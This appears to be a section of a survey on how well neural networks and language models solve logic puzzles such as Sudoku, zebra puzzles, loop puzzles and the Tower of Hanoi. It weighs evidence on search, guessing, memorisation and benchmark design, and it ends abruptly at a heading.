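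Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 puzzles, along with versions that rearranged the rows or swapped the digits. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM then solved 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Three language models from early 2025, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, solved none. The three had no training on these puzzles, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models in general.

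A more useful comparison is with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which had eight layers and made a single pass. It failed completely after training on the same 1,000 puzzles. With 3.8 million training puzzles it reached 16.9%, while HRM was nearly perfect. Repeated updates seem to matter a great deal.

Wang and colleagues read out HRM's current grid after each update to see how the model arrived at its answers. HRM filled in digits that broke the rules and then changed them, which reminded them of a depth-first search that backtracks from dead ends. They offered this as a first impression and left a definitive account to later work.

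### Evidence that HRM guesses

Ren and Liu blanked out a row or a single cell in completed grids and gave the resulting puzzles to HRM. It found the correct answer and kept it on only about 75% of them. On some, it found the solution in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. On a few, it never found the solution, even with one cell blank. HRM can also overwrite the given digits, because nothing in its design keeps them fixed.

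They trace the failure to HRM's training, which included only hard puzzles and so gave it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and the Sudoku-Extreme score rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. HRM had evidently not learned a procedure that works on every Sudoku. But a small change in the training data removed the fault, so the fault reveals little about how HRM solves hard puzzles.

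Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle it usually drops a little, stays level for many segments and then goes to zero almost at once. Ren and Liu take this sudden drop as evidence of guessing, arguing that a model that reasoned would approach the answer gradually. The evidence is weak, because a backtracking solver can also spend a long time on a wrong branch without visible progress, then finish quickly after it corrects the wrong digit.

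HRM's wrong answers are stronger evidence against a depth-first search. On some failed puzzles, its internal state stops changing even though the resulting grid breaks the rules. A systematic solver would detect the conflict and backtrack. Ren and Liu mapped the states around one such false fixed point and found that HRM moved to whichever fixed point was nearer, the false one or the true one.

Ren and Liu then counted the repeated digits in the grids that these states produce. Near the false fixed point, small changes in any direction tended to add repeats, although a larger change towards the solution would have removed them all. Local search, which repairs a complete assignment step by step, can get stuck in the same way. Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that HRM actually minimises such a count.

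If HRM works roughly like this, "guessing" is a misleading word for it. A blind guess would almost never fill 50 or more blanks correctly, so HRM must use a lot of information from the rules on each attempt. But it seems to lack a reliable way to move away from an incorrect grid.

### How extra attempts raised the score to 96.9%

Ren and Liu next gave HRM more attempts at each puzzle. One method relabels the digits, for example by swapping every 2 with every 7, lets HRM solve the new version and then reverses the change. Nine relabelled versions of each puzzle were enough for a large gain. The other method uses ten copies of HRM saved at different points in its training. Runs that don't decide to stop within the limit count as failures, and the remaining runs vote on the answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

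| Attempts | Original training | Partly solved puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled versions | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Ren and Liu take these gains as further evidence of guessing, since more attempts should help a deliberate reasoner less. But a search with a time limit also benefits from restarts, because relabelling can change the order in which a solver tries the digits, and therefore how soon it finds the answer.

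The attempts were also far from independent. If HRM had a 55% chance of solving each puzzle on every run, it would solve more than 99.9% of puzzles at least once in nine runs. The actual score with relabelled versions was 73.2%, so HRM must fail much more often on some puzzles than on others.

### Interventions on HRM's internal state

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) changed HRM's internal state during a run to test what it does. Setting the high-level state to zero lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points at the first of 16 steps and by 26.0 points at the last. Holding this state fixed after the start lowered it by 9.1 points. Moving a state from a late step to an earlier one raised accuracy slightly, while moving an early state to a later step lowered it. Using a state from a different puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's given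 digits.

These results suggest that the high-level state holds a solution that HRM improves as it runs, a process Rodrigues and Kang call constraint-aware iterative refinement. If each segment were a fresh guess, a late state would not be especially useful at an earlier step, so the results count against the simplest version of the guessing account. They are still compatible with Ren and Liu's observation that single puzzles improve in jumps, because the interventions measured averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found smooth improvement on average.

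The evidence for the "constraint-aware" claim is weaker. Simple classifiers that Rodrigues and Kang trained on HRM's state could detect with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. But removing the directions that the classifiers relied on did no more harm than removing random ones. The state contains this information, but the experiment doesn't show that HRM uses it in that form.

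A simpler recurrent transformer with one module did slightly better than HRM on complete puzzles, so repeated refinement seems to explain HRM's success better than its two-level design does.

### Sudoku-Extreme solved without a backtracking program

Later systems have scored higher than the augmented HRM's 96.9%. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) lists 87.4% for the Tiny Recursive Model, a simplified relative of HRM, and 98.75% for a probabilistic version of the Tiny Recursive Model. He and Wu's own network solved 99.99% of the 422,786 test puzzles within its step limit, and the remaining 27 when it ran longer.

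The network first learns the rules by counting. In 1,000 solved grids, it finds which pairs of cells never contain the same digit and which groups of cells always contain each digit exactly once. These are the complete rules of Sudoku. The 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box cannot repeat any of the nine digits, which gives 7,290 forbidden combinations. Each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes must also contain all nine digits, which gives 243 requirements.

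To solve a puzzle, the network starts with a digit in every cell and changes one cell at a time. Each broken rule has a weight that grows while the grid breaks it, until the weight is large enough to make one of the digits change. The network never keeps a stack of open guesses or goes back to an earlier one. It typically needs about 47,000 cell updates, which take roughly a tenth of a second on one processor core.

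When He and Wu removed the growing weights, the network solved no puzzles. When they replaced the weights with random noise, it solved 24.2% of a sample of 1,000 puzzles, while two older local search methods with the same rules solved about 37%. The network's success therefore depended on its memory of past conflicts and not on random changes alone.

A method that repairs complete grids can also solve a puzzle with a high backtrack count, so such a puzzle doesn't require backtracking. A high score on Sudoku-Extreme shows that a system can apply the rules of Sudoku thoroughly, but it doesn't show which kind of search the system used or whether it can reason about anything else.

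### Why the order of the answer matters

The training experiments on Sudoku used transformers that write their answers one token at a time, as language models do. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), the network had eight layers and 42 million parameters, and it learned from 1.8 million puzzles. For each blank, it wrote the row, the column and the digit. The training answers were the same in every condition, but the order of the cells differed:

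| Order of cells in training | Correct cells (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6 | 7.2 |
| Order used by a solver | 94.2 | 87.2 |

The solver applied seven human techniques, starting with the easiest, and filled cells as they became forced. In this order, each digit takes only a few further steps to deduce. With a fixed order, the network has to fill the top-left blank first, even if that means working through a long chain of other deductions before it writes anything. Both orders use the same number of written tokens, so the gain comes from letting each digit help with the next.

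Shah and colleagues also gave the networks the position of the next cell to fill. With this hint, the network trained in the solver's order got 99.0% of cells right, so most of its earlier errors came from choosing a cell whose digit it couldn't yet determine. The hint hardly helped the network trained in random order, which got only 54.6% right, so it had not learned to work out even the easy cells.

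The solver-order network failed 12.8% of puzzles but got only 5.8% of all cells wrong, so it must have got nearly half the cells wrong in the average failed puzzle. One early mistake evidently led to many others. Beam search made this less common by keeping several partial answers and continuing the most probable ones. With five partial answers, the network solved 94.2% of the puzzles.

Shah and colleagues kept only puzzles that the seven techniques can solve without guessing, so these scores are not evidence that the network can handle nested guesses. The network learned to search for the next cell to fill. Shah and colleagues could also read the possible digits for each cell from the network's internal values, but Rodrigues and Kang's results for HRM show why a network may not use information that can be read from it.

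### When learned backtracking beats direct answers

Qin and colleagues studied harder Sudoku puzzles, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled at the start. Their search program applied seven human techniques, guessed a digit when stuck and backtracked from dead ends. As in their experiment on the arithmetic game CountDown, they trained one network on full search records and another only on correct solutions. At test time, both networks used the same total computation, the first for a single long search and the second for many separate attempts.

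On Sudoku, the network that had learned to backtrack did better than the one that gave direct answers at all four sizes tested, from 3 million to 144 million parameters, but it did worse on CountDown. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search tree. A CountDown solution with four numbers needs only three operations, but a Sudoku with 60 blanks needs 60 correct digits.

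Depth should matter because uncorrected errors add up. At 90% accuracy per choice, a network completes three choices without an error in 73% of attempts, and completes 60 in only about 0.2%. A network that backtracks can correct a wrong digit and keep the others. But its advantage on Sudoku shrank as the searches got longer. Qin and colleagues think it may lose track of the positions it has already visited.

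The CountDown network also learned from much weaker searches. The search program solved only 57% of the CountDown problems, compared with about 98% of the Sudoku puzzles. After Qin and colleagues trained the CountDown network further with rewards for correct answers, it solved nearly 70%. Some of its earlier disadvantage therefore came from poor examples rather than from backtracking itself. A cleaner test of depth would vary the number of blanks in Sudoku puzzles while keeping the search program's success rate the same.

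### Exact rules in the decoder

Some systems add a program that stops a language model from writing an answer that breaks the rules. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, built one for diffusion language models, which predict all the blank positions in an answer at once and make the most confident predictions final over several rounds. In each round, the program picks the complete, rule-abiding answer to which the model gives the highest total score.

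With this program, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion) solved all 900 4×4 Sudokus in a test set. When the program enforced only the answer format and the given digits, they solved 26.9% and 33.7%. The perfect score does not establish that the models knew how to solve Sudoku and needed only a little help with the rules.

Su and Zhang then replaced the models' scores with equal scores for every digit, which carry no information. The program still solved all 900 puzzles. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so enforcing every rule and every given digit leaves only one possible answer.

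Pelánek's 4×4 example has 11 blanks, which can be filled with four possible digits in about 4.2 million ways. Requiring every row to contain four different digits leaves 432 ways, and adding the column and box rules leaves one. Partial help can therefore raise a score too, because a random fill that follows the row rule is thousands of times more likely to be correct than one chosen without it.

The same argument applies to 9×9 puzzles, although exact enforcement takes more computation there. Any Sudoku result from a model with such help needs to be compared with the result the same program gets when given uninformative scores. If the two match, the result measures the program's ability rather than the model's.

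The model's own choices matter when the rules allow several answers. Su and Zhang also tested models on an arithmetic task in which the rules allowed 96 expressions, only one of them correct. With the rules enforced, the models chose the correct expression 0.8% to 1.4% of the time, about as often as chance. In the menu test, GPT-4 Turbo had to translate each problem into clauses before MiniSAT could solve it. In the Sudoku test, the testers supplied the constraints too, so a perfect score doesn't show that the models understood the rules or could work out what follows from them.

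## Logic-grid and loop puzzles graded by solver effort

A standard Sudoku board has 81 cells, so puzzles can differ in difficulty but not in size. Logic-grid and loop puzzles come in many sizes, and larger ones usually take a solver more work. When a language model fails on a larger puzzle, the cause could be the extra search or just the larger input.

### A three-house puzzle

In a logic-grid puzzle, often called a zebra puzzle after a famous example, the solver works out who lives in each house of a row and what each person drinks, owns or does. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses. The residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter, the drinks are milk, tea and water, and the hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. There are six clues:

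1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

This puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem whose nine variables are the name, drink and hobby for each house. Its constraints are the six clues and the requirement that each name, drink and hobby appears exactly once.

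Clue 4 puts someone to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker is not in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. Eric therefore lives in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1 or house 3, so he is the cook in house 2 and drinks water. That leaves Peter in house 1 with tea. Eric must be the photographer, because house 1 is ruled out and house 2 has the cook. That makes Peter the gardener. Propagation solves this puzzle without guessing, but larger puzzles can require trial assumptions.

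### How ZebraLogic measures difficulty

To make a puzzle, Lin and colleagues' program fills a grid at random and lists every clue that is true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a SAT solver to check that the puzzle still has only one solution, and stops when it can't remove any more. It tends to remove the most direct clues first, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3". The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes (name, drink and so on).

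The first measure of difficulty is the number of possible grids before the solver reads the clues. With N houses, each attribute's values can appear in N! orders, so M attributes give (N!)^M grids. The example above has 6^3, or 216. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 10^17.

The second measure is the number of conflicts encountered by Z3, a solver that handles a wider range of constraints than plain SAT clauses. Because this number varies between runs, Lin and colleagues averaged it over 32 runs for each puzzle. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by propagation alone.

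They counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of possible grids:

| Model | All | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
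| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison slightly favors o1, because Lin and colleagues took its best result from three runs but ran the other models only once. Accuracy fell just as clearly with more conflicts. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10^7 possible grids or 20 conflicts.

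### Larger models, more attempts and longer reasoning

Larger models helped mainly on small puzzles. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was twice as accurate as the 8-billion version on the smallest group of puzzles, but it solved only 1.5% of those in the third-smallest group.

Repeated sampling looks more effective than it is, because some puzzles are small enough to solve by guessing. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the model's score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%. It solved 99.7% of the smallest puzzles, but these have so few possible grids that random guessing would solve about 81% of them in 128 attempts. In the next size group, guessing would solve about 2% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 92.9%, so it must have used much of the information in the clues. It still solved only 7% of the largest puzzles.

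Someone using the model also has to pick the right attempt without knowing the answer. Choosing by majority vote among 32 attempts gave 38.0% accuracy. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its answer gave 33.0%, and asking again lowered that to 32.1%.

Longer reasoning made much more difference. The early o1 models wrote about 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o wrote in its visible answers. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts, and Lin and colleagues suggest it may have reached the limit of its reasoning capacity there.

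As with R1's longer traces on dense formulas, the extra tokens may reflect longer puzzles instead of more search, since puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have more clues and cells. The visible explanations don't make clear which is the case. In one, o1 excluded houses 1, 4 and 5 and concluded that a person lived in house 3, without ruling out house 2. However, summaries of the hidden reasoning showed o1 noticing contradictions and reconsidering assumptions, which Lin and colleagues rarely saw in GPT-4o.

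### Newer ZebraLogic scores

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) gives 91.7% as the highest score on the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026. That score belongs to o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably lacks results for the strongest newer models. o3-mini failed 83 puzzles in total, so it must have solved at least 58% of the 200 largest, well above o1's 42.5%. ZebraLogic can still separate weaker models, but it probably has too few hard puzzles left to rank the best current ones.

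The same paper presents a hybrid system that scores 97.9%. A language model with 24 billion parameters translates the clues and a symbolic solver does the search, so the score mostly measures translation. With a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, the system solved 84.75% of the puzzles in a harder set called ZebraExtreme.

### Clue types and grid size in Mystery-Zebra

ZebraLogic mixes clue types freely, while *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) grades puzzles by clue type as well as size. Its benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, includes 4,250 new puzzles with two to seven houses and one to seven attributes. The 12 clue levels run from clues that fix a close relation, such as "directly to the left of", to clues that exclude little, such as "A is not B, or A is not C, or both". Each puzzle contains at least one clue of its level and may also contain easier ones.

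Six open models from 2023 and 2024 were scored by the share of cells they filled correctly. Across all the models, the number of houses had the strongest correlation with the score (−0.70), compared with −0.22 for the number of attributes and −0.17 for the clue level. Part of the correlation with the number of houses comes from the scoring, because a model that ignores the clues gets 50% of cells right with two houses and 14% with seven. Mistral-7B rarely did better than chance, and its score still had a correlation of −0.71 with the number of houses.

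The effect of clue level is also smaller than it looks, because some levels leave out the easiest sizes. Levels 2 and 7 have no two-house puzzles, because they use clues that place one item between two others, which requires at least three houses. Beyer and Reed think these clues may be why scores were unusually low at both levels. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the six models, the published scores by size imply an average across the first nine levels of about 52% with every size included and 44% without the two-house puzzles. The model scored 43% at both level 2 and level 7, so size alone can explain the dip.

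Levels 10 to 12 also leave out single-attribute puzzles. Llama averaged 33% there, compared with 52% at the levels that include every size. By the same rough calculation, the missing sizes account for about 12 points of the 19-point difference and the harder clues for about 7.

### New words for a famous puzzle

The other part of Mystery-Zebra keeps the logic fixed and changes the words. Beyer and Reed took two famous five-house puzzles, whose solutions are widely available online, and replaced some or all of the items. For example, colours might become other colours, or drinks might become hobbies.

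GPT-4o was almost perfect on the original "Einstein" puzzle but scored close to chance (20% of cells) when every item was new. DeepSeek R1 did well until more than two of the five attributes had changed. In the partly changed puzzles, it filled the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. A solver working from the clues would have no reason to do better on the familiar rows, so R1 was probably remembering part of the published solution.

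The fall to chance is weaker evidence about how these models reason on unfamiliar puzzles. The reworded clues use "on the left of" to mean "directly to the left of", but the GPT models often read it as "somewhere to the left". That reading rules out fewer grids, so even a careful search could end in the wrong one. The misreading would not affect a model that remembers the original solution.

### Loops, bridges and mirrors in TopoBench

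*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles whose rules concern the shape of a whole board. In Loopy, also known as Slitherlink, the solver draws one closed loop along the lines of a grid, and a number in a cell shows how many of that cell's sides belong to the loop. A drawing can satisfy every number and still be wrong because it forms two loops.

The other five families are:

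- Flow Free, where paths join matching dots without crossing and fill the board
- Bridges, where bridges connect numbered islands into one network
- Galaxies, where the solver divides the board into regions that look the same after half a turn
- Undead, where monsters must be visible in the right numbers along lines of sight that mirrors deflect
- Pattern, also called Nonogram, where numbers give the lengths of filled runs in each row and column

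Each family has 50 puzzles in each of three tiers. The table gives the percentage solved by two reasoning models, which stronger ones have since replaced. The puzzle generator's "depth setting" controls how hard the required deductions are.

| Family | Board width | Depth setting | GPT-5 mini: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepSeek V3.2: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | 5–6, 7–8, 9–12 | None | 66 | 22 | 2 | 64 | 22 | 0 |
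| Bridges | 5, 7, 10 | Rises twice | 90 | 72 | 44 | 94 | 88 | 40 |
| Loopy | 5, 7, 10 | Rises twice | 32 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5, 7, 10 | Rises once | 58 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Undead | 4, 5, 7 | Rises twice | 88 | 80 | 52 | 76 | 46 | 10 |
| Pattern | 5, 7, 10 | None | 92 | 90 | 44 | 82 | 64 | 12 |
| Average | | | 71 | 44 | 24 | 58 | 37 | 10 |

The results don't show whether scores drop between tiers because deductions get deeper or because boards get larger. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that boards grow only modestly between tiers while the depth of deduction rises substantially, but a 10×10 board has four times as many cells as a 5×5 board. Scores also fell about as far on Pattern, which has no depth setting, as on Bridges, which has one. Larger Pattern boards may need deeper deductions too, so this comparison doesn't show that depth is unimportant.

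### Search, state tracking or reading the board

Maniparambil and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label errors in 750 of DeepSeek's reasoning traces. In the 455 traces that ended in a wrong answer, the most common label was giving up (76%), but DeepSeek gave up only after at least 22,000 tokens, so earlier problems probably led it to do so. About a third of the failed traces stuck with a wrong partial solution for several steps, and about a third repeated the same reasoning. DeepSeek lost track of the board in 18% of them and made a move that broke the rules in 4%.

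They then planted such errors to see which ones did harm. DeepSeek received roughly the first 15% of a solution, either correct or altered, and had to continue. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the correct start:

| Planted error | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong line of play | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| A move that breaks the rules | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Boards that don't match the listed moves | −7.8 | −11.7 |
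| Repeated dead ends followed by backtracking | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A solver that backtracks reliably would recover from a wrong line of play, so the largest drop suggests a weakness in search. The drop may overstate that weakness because the prompt asked DeepSeek to continue from the given moves, which it may have treated as correct. Planted rule-breaking moves did a lot of harm, but DeepSeek made such moves too rarely on its own for them to explain many of its failures.

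Reading the board mattered at least as much on Bridges. The standard prompt draws the board in text characters, and a model's tokens often straddle two cells. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same boards as comma-separated numbers, which gives each row the same number of tokens without changing the search required. Averaged over the three tiers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges rose from 58.0% to 95.3%, and DeepSeek's from 74.0% to 91.3%. These averages imply that accuracy on the hard tier rose from 22% to at least 86% for Gemini and from 40% to at least 74% for DeepSeek, even if both models solved every easy and medium puzzle in the new format.

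But the new format lowered accuracy on some families. DeepSeek's accuracy on Undead fell from 44% to 18%, and GPT-5 mini's on Pattern fell from 75% to 53%. The best layout evidently depends on the puzzle, so a single format can make one family look harder to reason about than another.

In a further test on hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek could query a program that kept the board up to date and listed the legal moves and the bridges each island still needed. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 50%. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck on Bridges is extracting constraints from the board, not reasoning over them. The results from changing the format support this better than the results with the program. The gain with the program could be chance, since the test used only 50 puzzles, and DeepSeek still failed half of them with an accurate account of the board.

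### Adding conditions and changing the structure in X-RAY

In *X-RAY*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the sources of difficulty separately, using problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry instead of grid puzzles. They translated each problem into code that a solver can check, then altered the code and generated a new question from it. They described each problem by how many constraints apply at once, how deeply conditions are nested, how strongly the constraints share variables, and how many dependent steps lead to the answer.

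They distinguish two kinds of change. Refinement adds a condition that removes some of the existing solutions. Restructuring changes how the parts of the problem depend on one another, for example by making a condition rely on a new intermediate quantity. Restructuring hurt the models more. Gao and colleagues looked at pairs of difficulty measures and found that all eight models did worst on problems that combined deep reasoning with complex expressions. Most models did fairly well when only one of these was high, but their accuracy fell steeply when both were.

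One example shows why refinement may look harmless. The original question asks how many numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and have only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as digits, and the answer is 28. The refined version also requires the sum of the digits to be prime. A number divisible by 3 has a digit sum divisible by 3, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself, so only the number 3 qualifies. The extra condition makes the problem easier for anyone who notices this.

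The example of restructuring is a different problem, in which the solver must work out which postage stamps can make up every amount in a range. The two problems also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of restructuring. The evidence on depth and complexity is also sparsest where it matters most, because few problems scored high on both.

### Separating size from solver effort

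Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of possible grids and against solver conflicts. Both measures generally rise with grid size, so the plots can't show which one better predicts failure. Solver effort isn't the obvious choice, since it did not predict the accuracy of the models Verma tested on Tseitin formulas.

Puzzles with two houses can be made larger without adding search. In ZebraLogic, every clue in such a puzzle either places an item or states that two items are in the same house or in different ones, so propagation solves the puzzle however many attributes it has. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) reports accuracy by grid size for a system in which small language models write the clues as code and Z3 solves the puzzle. With two houses, accuracy fell from 94.5% with three attributes to 73.0% with six, a drop that search can't explain. Across all sizes, 65% of the system's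 failures came from using names that were not on the puzzle's list, and another 24% from output that stopped before all the clues were written.

Mystery-Zebra allows a rough comparison between puzzles that are similar in size but can need different amounts of search. A puzzle with two houses and seven attributes has 14 cells, and one with three houses and five attributes has 15. The two-house puzzles are a form of 2-SAT, which never needs more than one open assumption, whereas the three-house puzzles can need more. Llama 3.3 filled 85% of cells correctly in the two-house puzzles and 54% in the three-house puzzles, or 0.70 and 0.31 on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. This suggests that search adds difficulty beyond the amount of text, although the three-house puzzles also include some harder types of clue.

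Beyer and Reed came closest to holding size fixed while varying depth. They gave models the two famous puzzles and asked where a single item belonged, choosing items that a published solution places early or late. The puzzle stays the same whichever item the question names. All the models could place the items from the first two steps. On the versions with new words, accuracy dropped for items from the third step onward, with some recovery at late steps where only one or two places were left. This is limited evidence that depth matters, because it comes from two puzzles and one order of solution for each.

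Size and solver effort therefore both seem to matter, and no result here establishes that effort is the better predictor. ZebraLogic could provide a fairer test, because it has 40 puzzles of each size, and conflict counts can be compared among puzzles of the same size. A tester could also put back some of the clues that the generator removed. This would lengthen the text and leave the grid unchanged, but it would usually reduce the solver's work. A model's accuracy should then rise if its difficulty is with search, and fall if its difficulty is with the amount of text.

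## Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and the dispute over accuracy collapse

A larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more moves but no more search, unlike a larger logic-grid puzzle, which usually takes more search. This difference is central to a dispute that began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. Critics replied that some answers were too long to write out and some puzzles had no solution.

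### Four puzzles and three regimes

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack stands on the third peg. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers face each other on a line with one empty space between them. They change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks by moving one top block at a time.

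Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek R1 with the non-reasoning V3. They also tested o3-mini and a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on the largest. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at 3 pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

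The models' reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how far reasoning effort can scale. Models also wrote less on the hardest graph-path problems, and a token limit was not the cause there either.

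### Length without search

To move ten disks to the third peg, a solver moves the top nine to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten.

A solver can also work out each move directly from its number. Every odd-numbered move uses the smallest disk, which always travels round the pegs in the same direction. For an even-numbered move, the solver counts how many times the move number divides evenly by 2 and adds one to get the disk's number, counting from the smallest. That disk has only one legal move. For example, 12 divides evenly by 2 twice, so move 12 uses disk 3. A ten-disk solution is therefore very long but never requires the solver to try out an assumption.

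River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs and a boat for two takes 11 crossings, but a solver has to search for them. There are 21 ways to load the boat for the first crossing, and 9 of them are safe. A plan that always sent two people over and brought one back would finish in nine crossings, but no such plan is safe. In every solution, an actor and agent who have both crossed go back together at some point. That step looks like lost progress, so a solver has to look ahead to see why it helps.

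The search is small, since the six people and the boat have only 128 possible arrangements, including unsafe ones. But searching can still cause errors that the length of the answer does not reflect. A solver that was 99% accurate per crossing would write out a known 11-crossing plan correctly about 90% of the time. If it had to check 100 possible boatloads to find the plan, with 99% accuracy on each check, it would succeed about 37% of the time. In one published trace with just two pairs, Claude mistook a safe position for a violation.

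Shojaee and colleagues measure depth by the number of moves, but they acknowledge that this does not predict which puzzle is harder. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare in the training data. Another possible reason is that River Crossing requires search.

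### How fast accuracy should fall

If a model is 99.9% accurate per move and its errors are independent, it solves a ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. At the same accuracy, it would solve a five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, which matches Claude's near-perfect score. But it would also solve an eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, and Claude scored close to zero on those. Independent errors at a constant rate therefore do not explain the collapse.

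Errors that are not independent might. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors build up in attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. Once their total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Because the errors have a common source, they can push in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

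accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The table compares this curve with independent slips, with both set to 97% at five disks:

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips (%) | Shared errors, q = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 | 97 |
| 6 | 63 | 94 | 57 |
| 7 | 127 | 88 | 19 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 | 0.3 |

Adding three disks could therefore reduce a model's accuracy from near-perfect to near zero even if the model used the same method throughout. This is only an illustration, because Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks. They shuffled the labels so that a memorised solution would not work, supplied a rule for each move and asked for the first c moves. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 followed the formula.

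They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Their formula has two adjustable numbers and can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The formula failed completely on only one task, ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Its accuracy followed the curve once the prompt required one particular procedure, so the model may have been switching between methods at different lengths. A departure from the curve may therefore be better evidence of a change of method than the collapse is.

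Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. The 10-disk solution is identical to the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution, so a model that applied the recursion in the same way should get equally far in both. If the difference is not chance, the number of disks affected how Claude worked even when the correct moves were the same.

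### Output limits and unfinished lists

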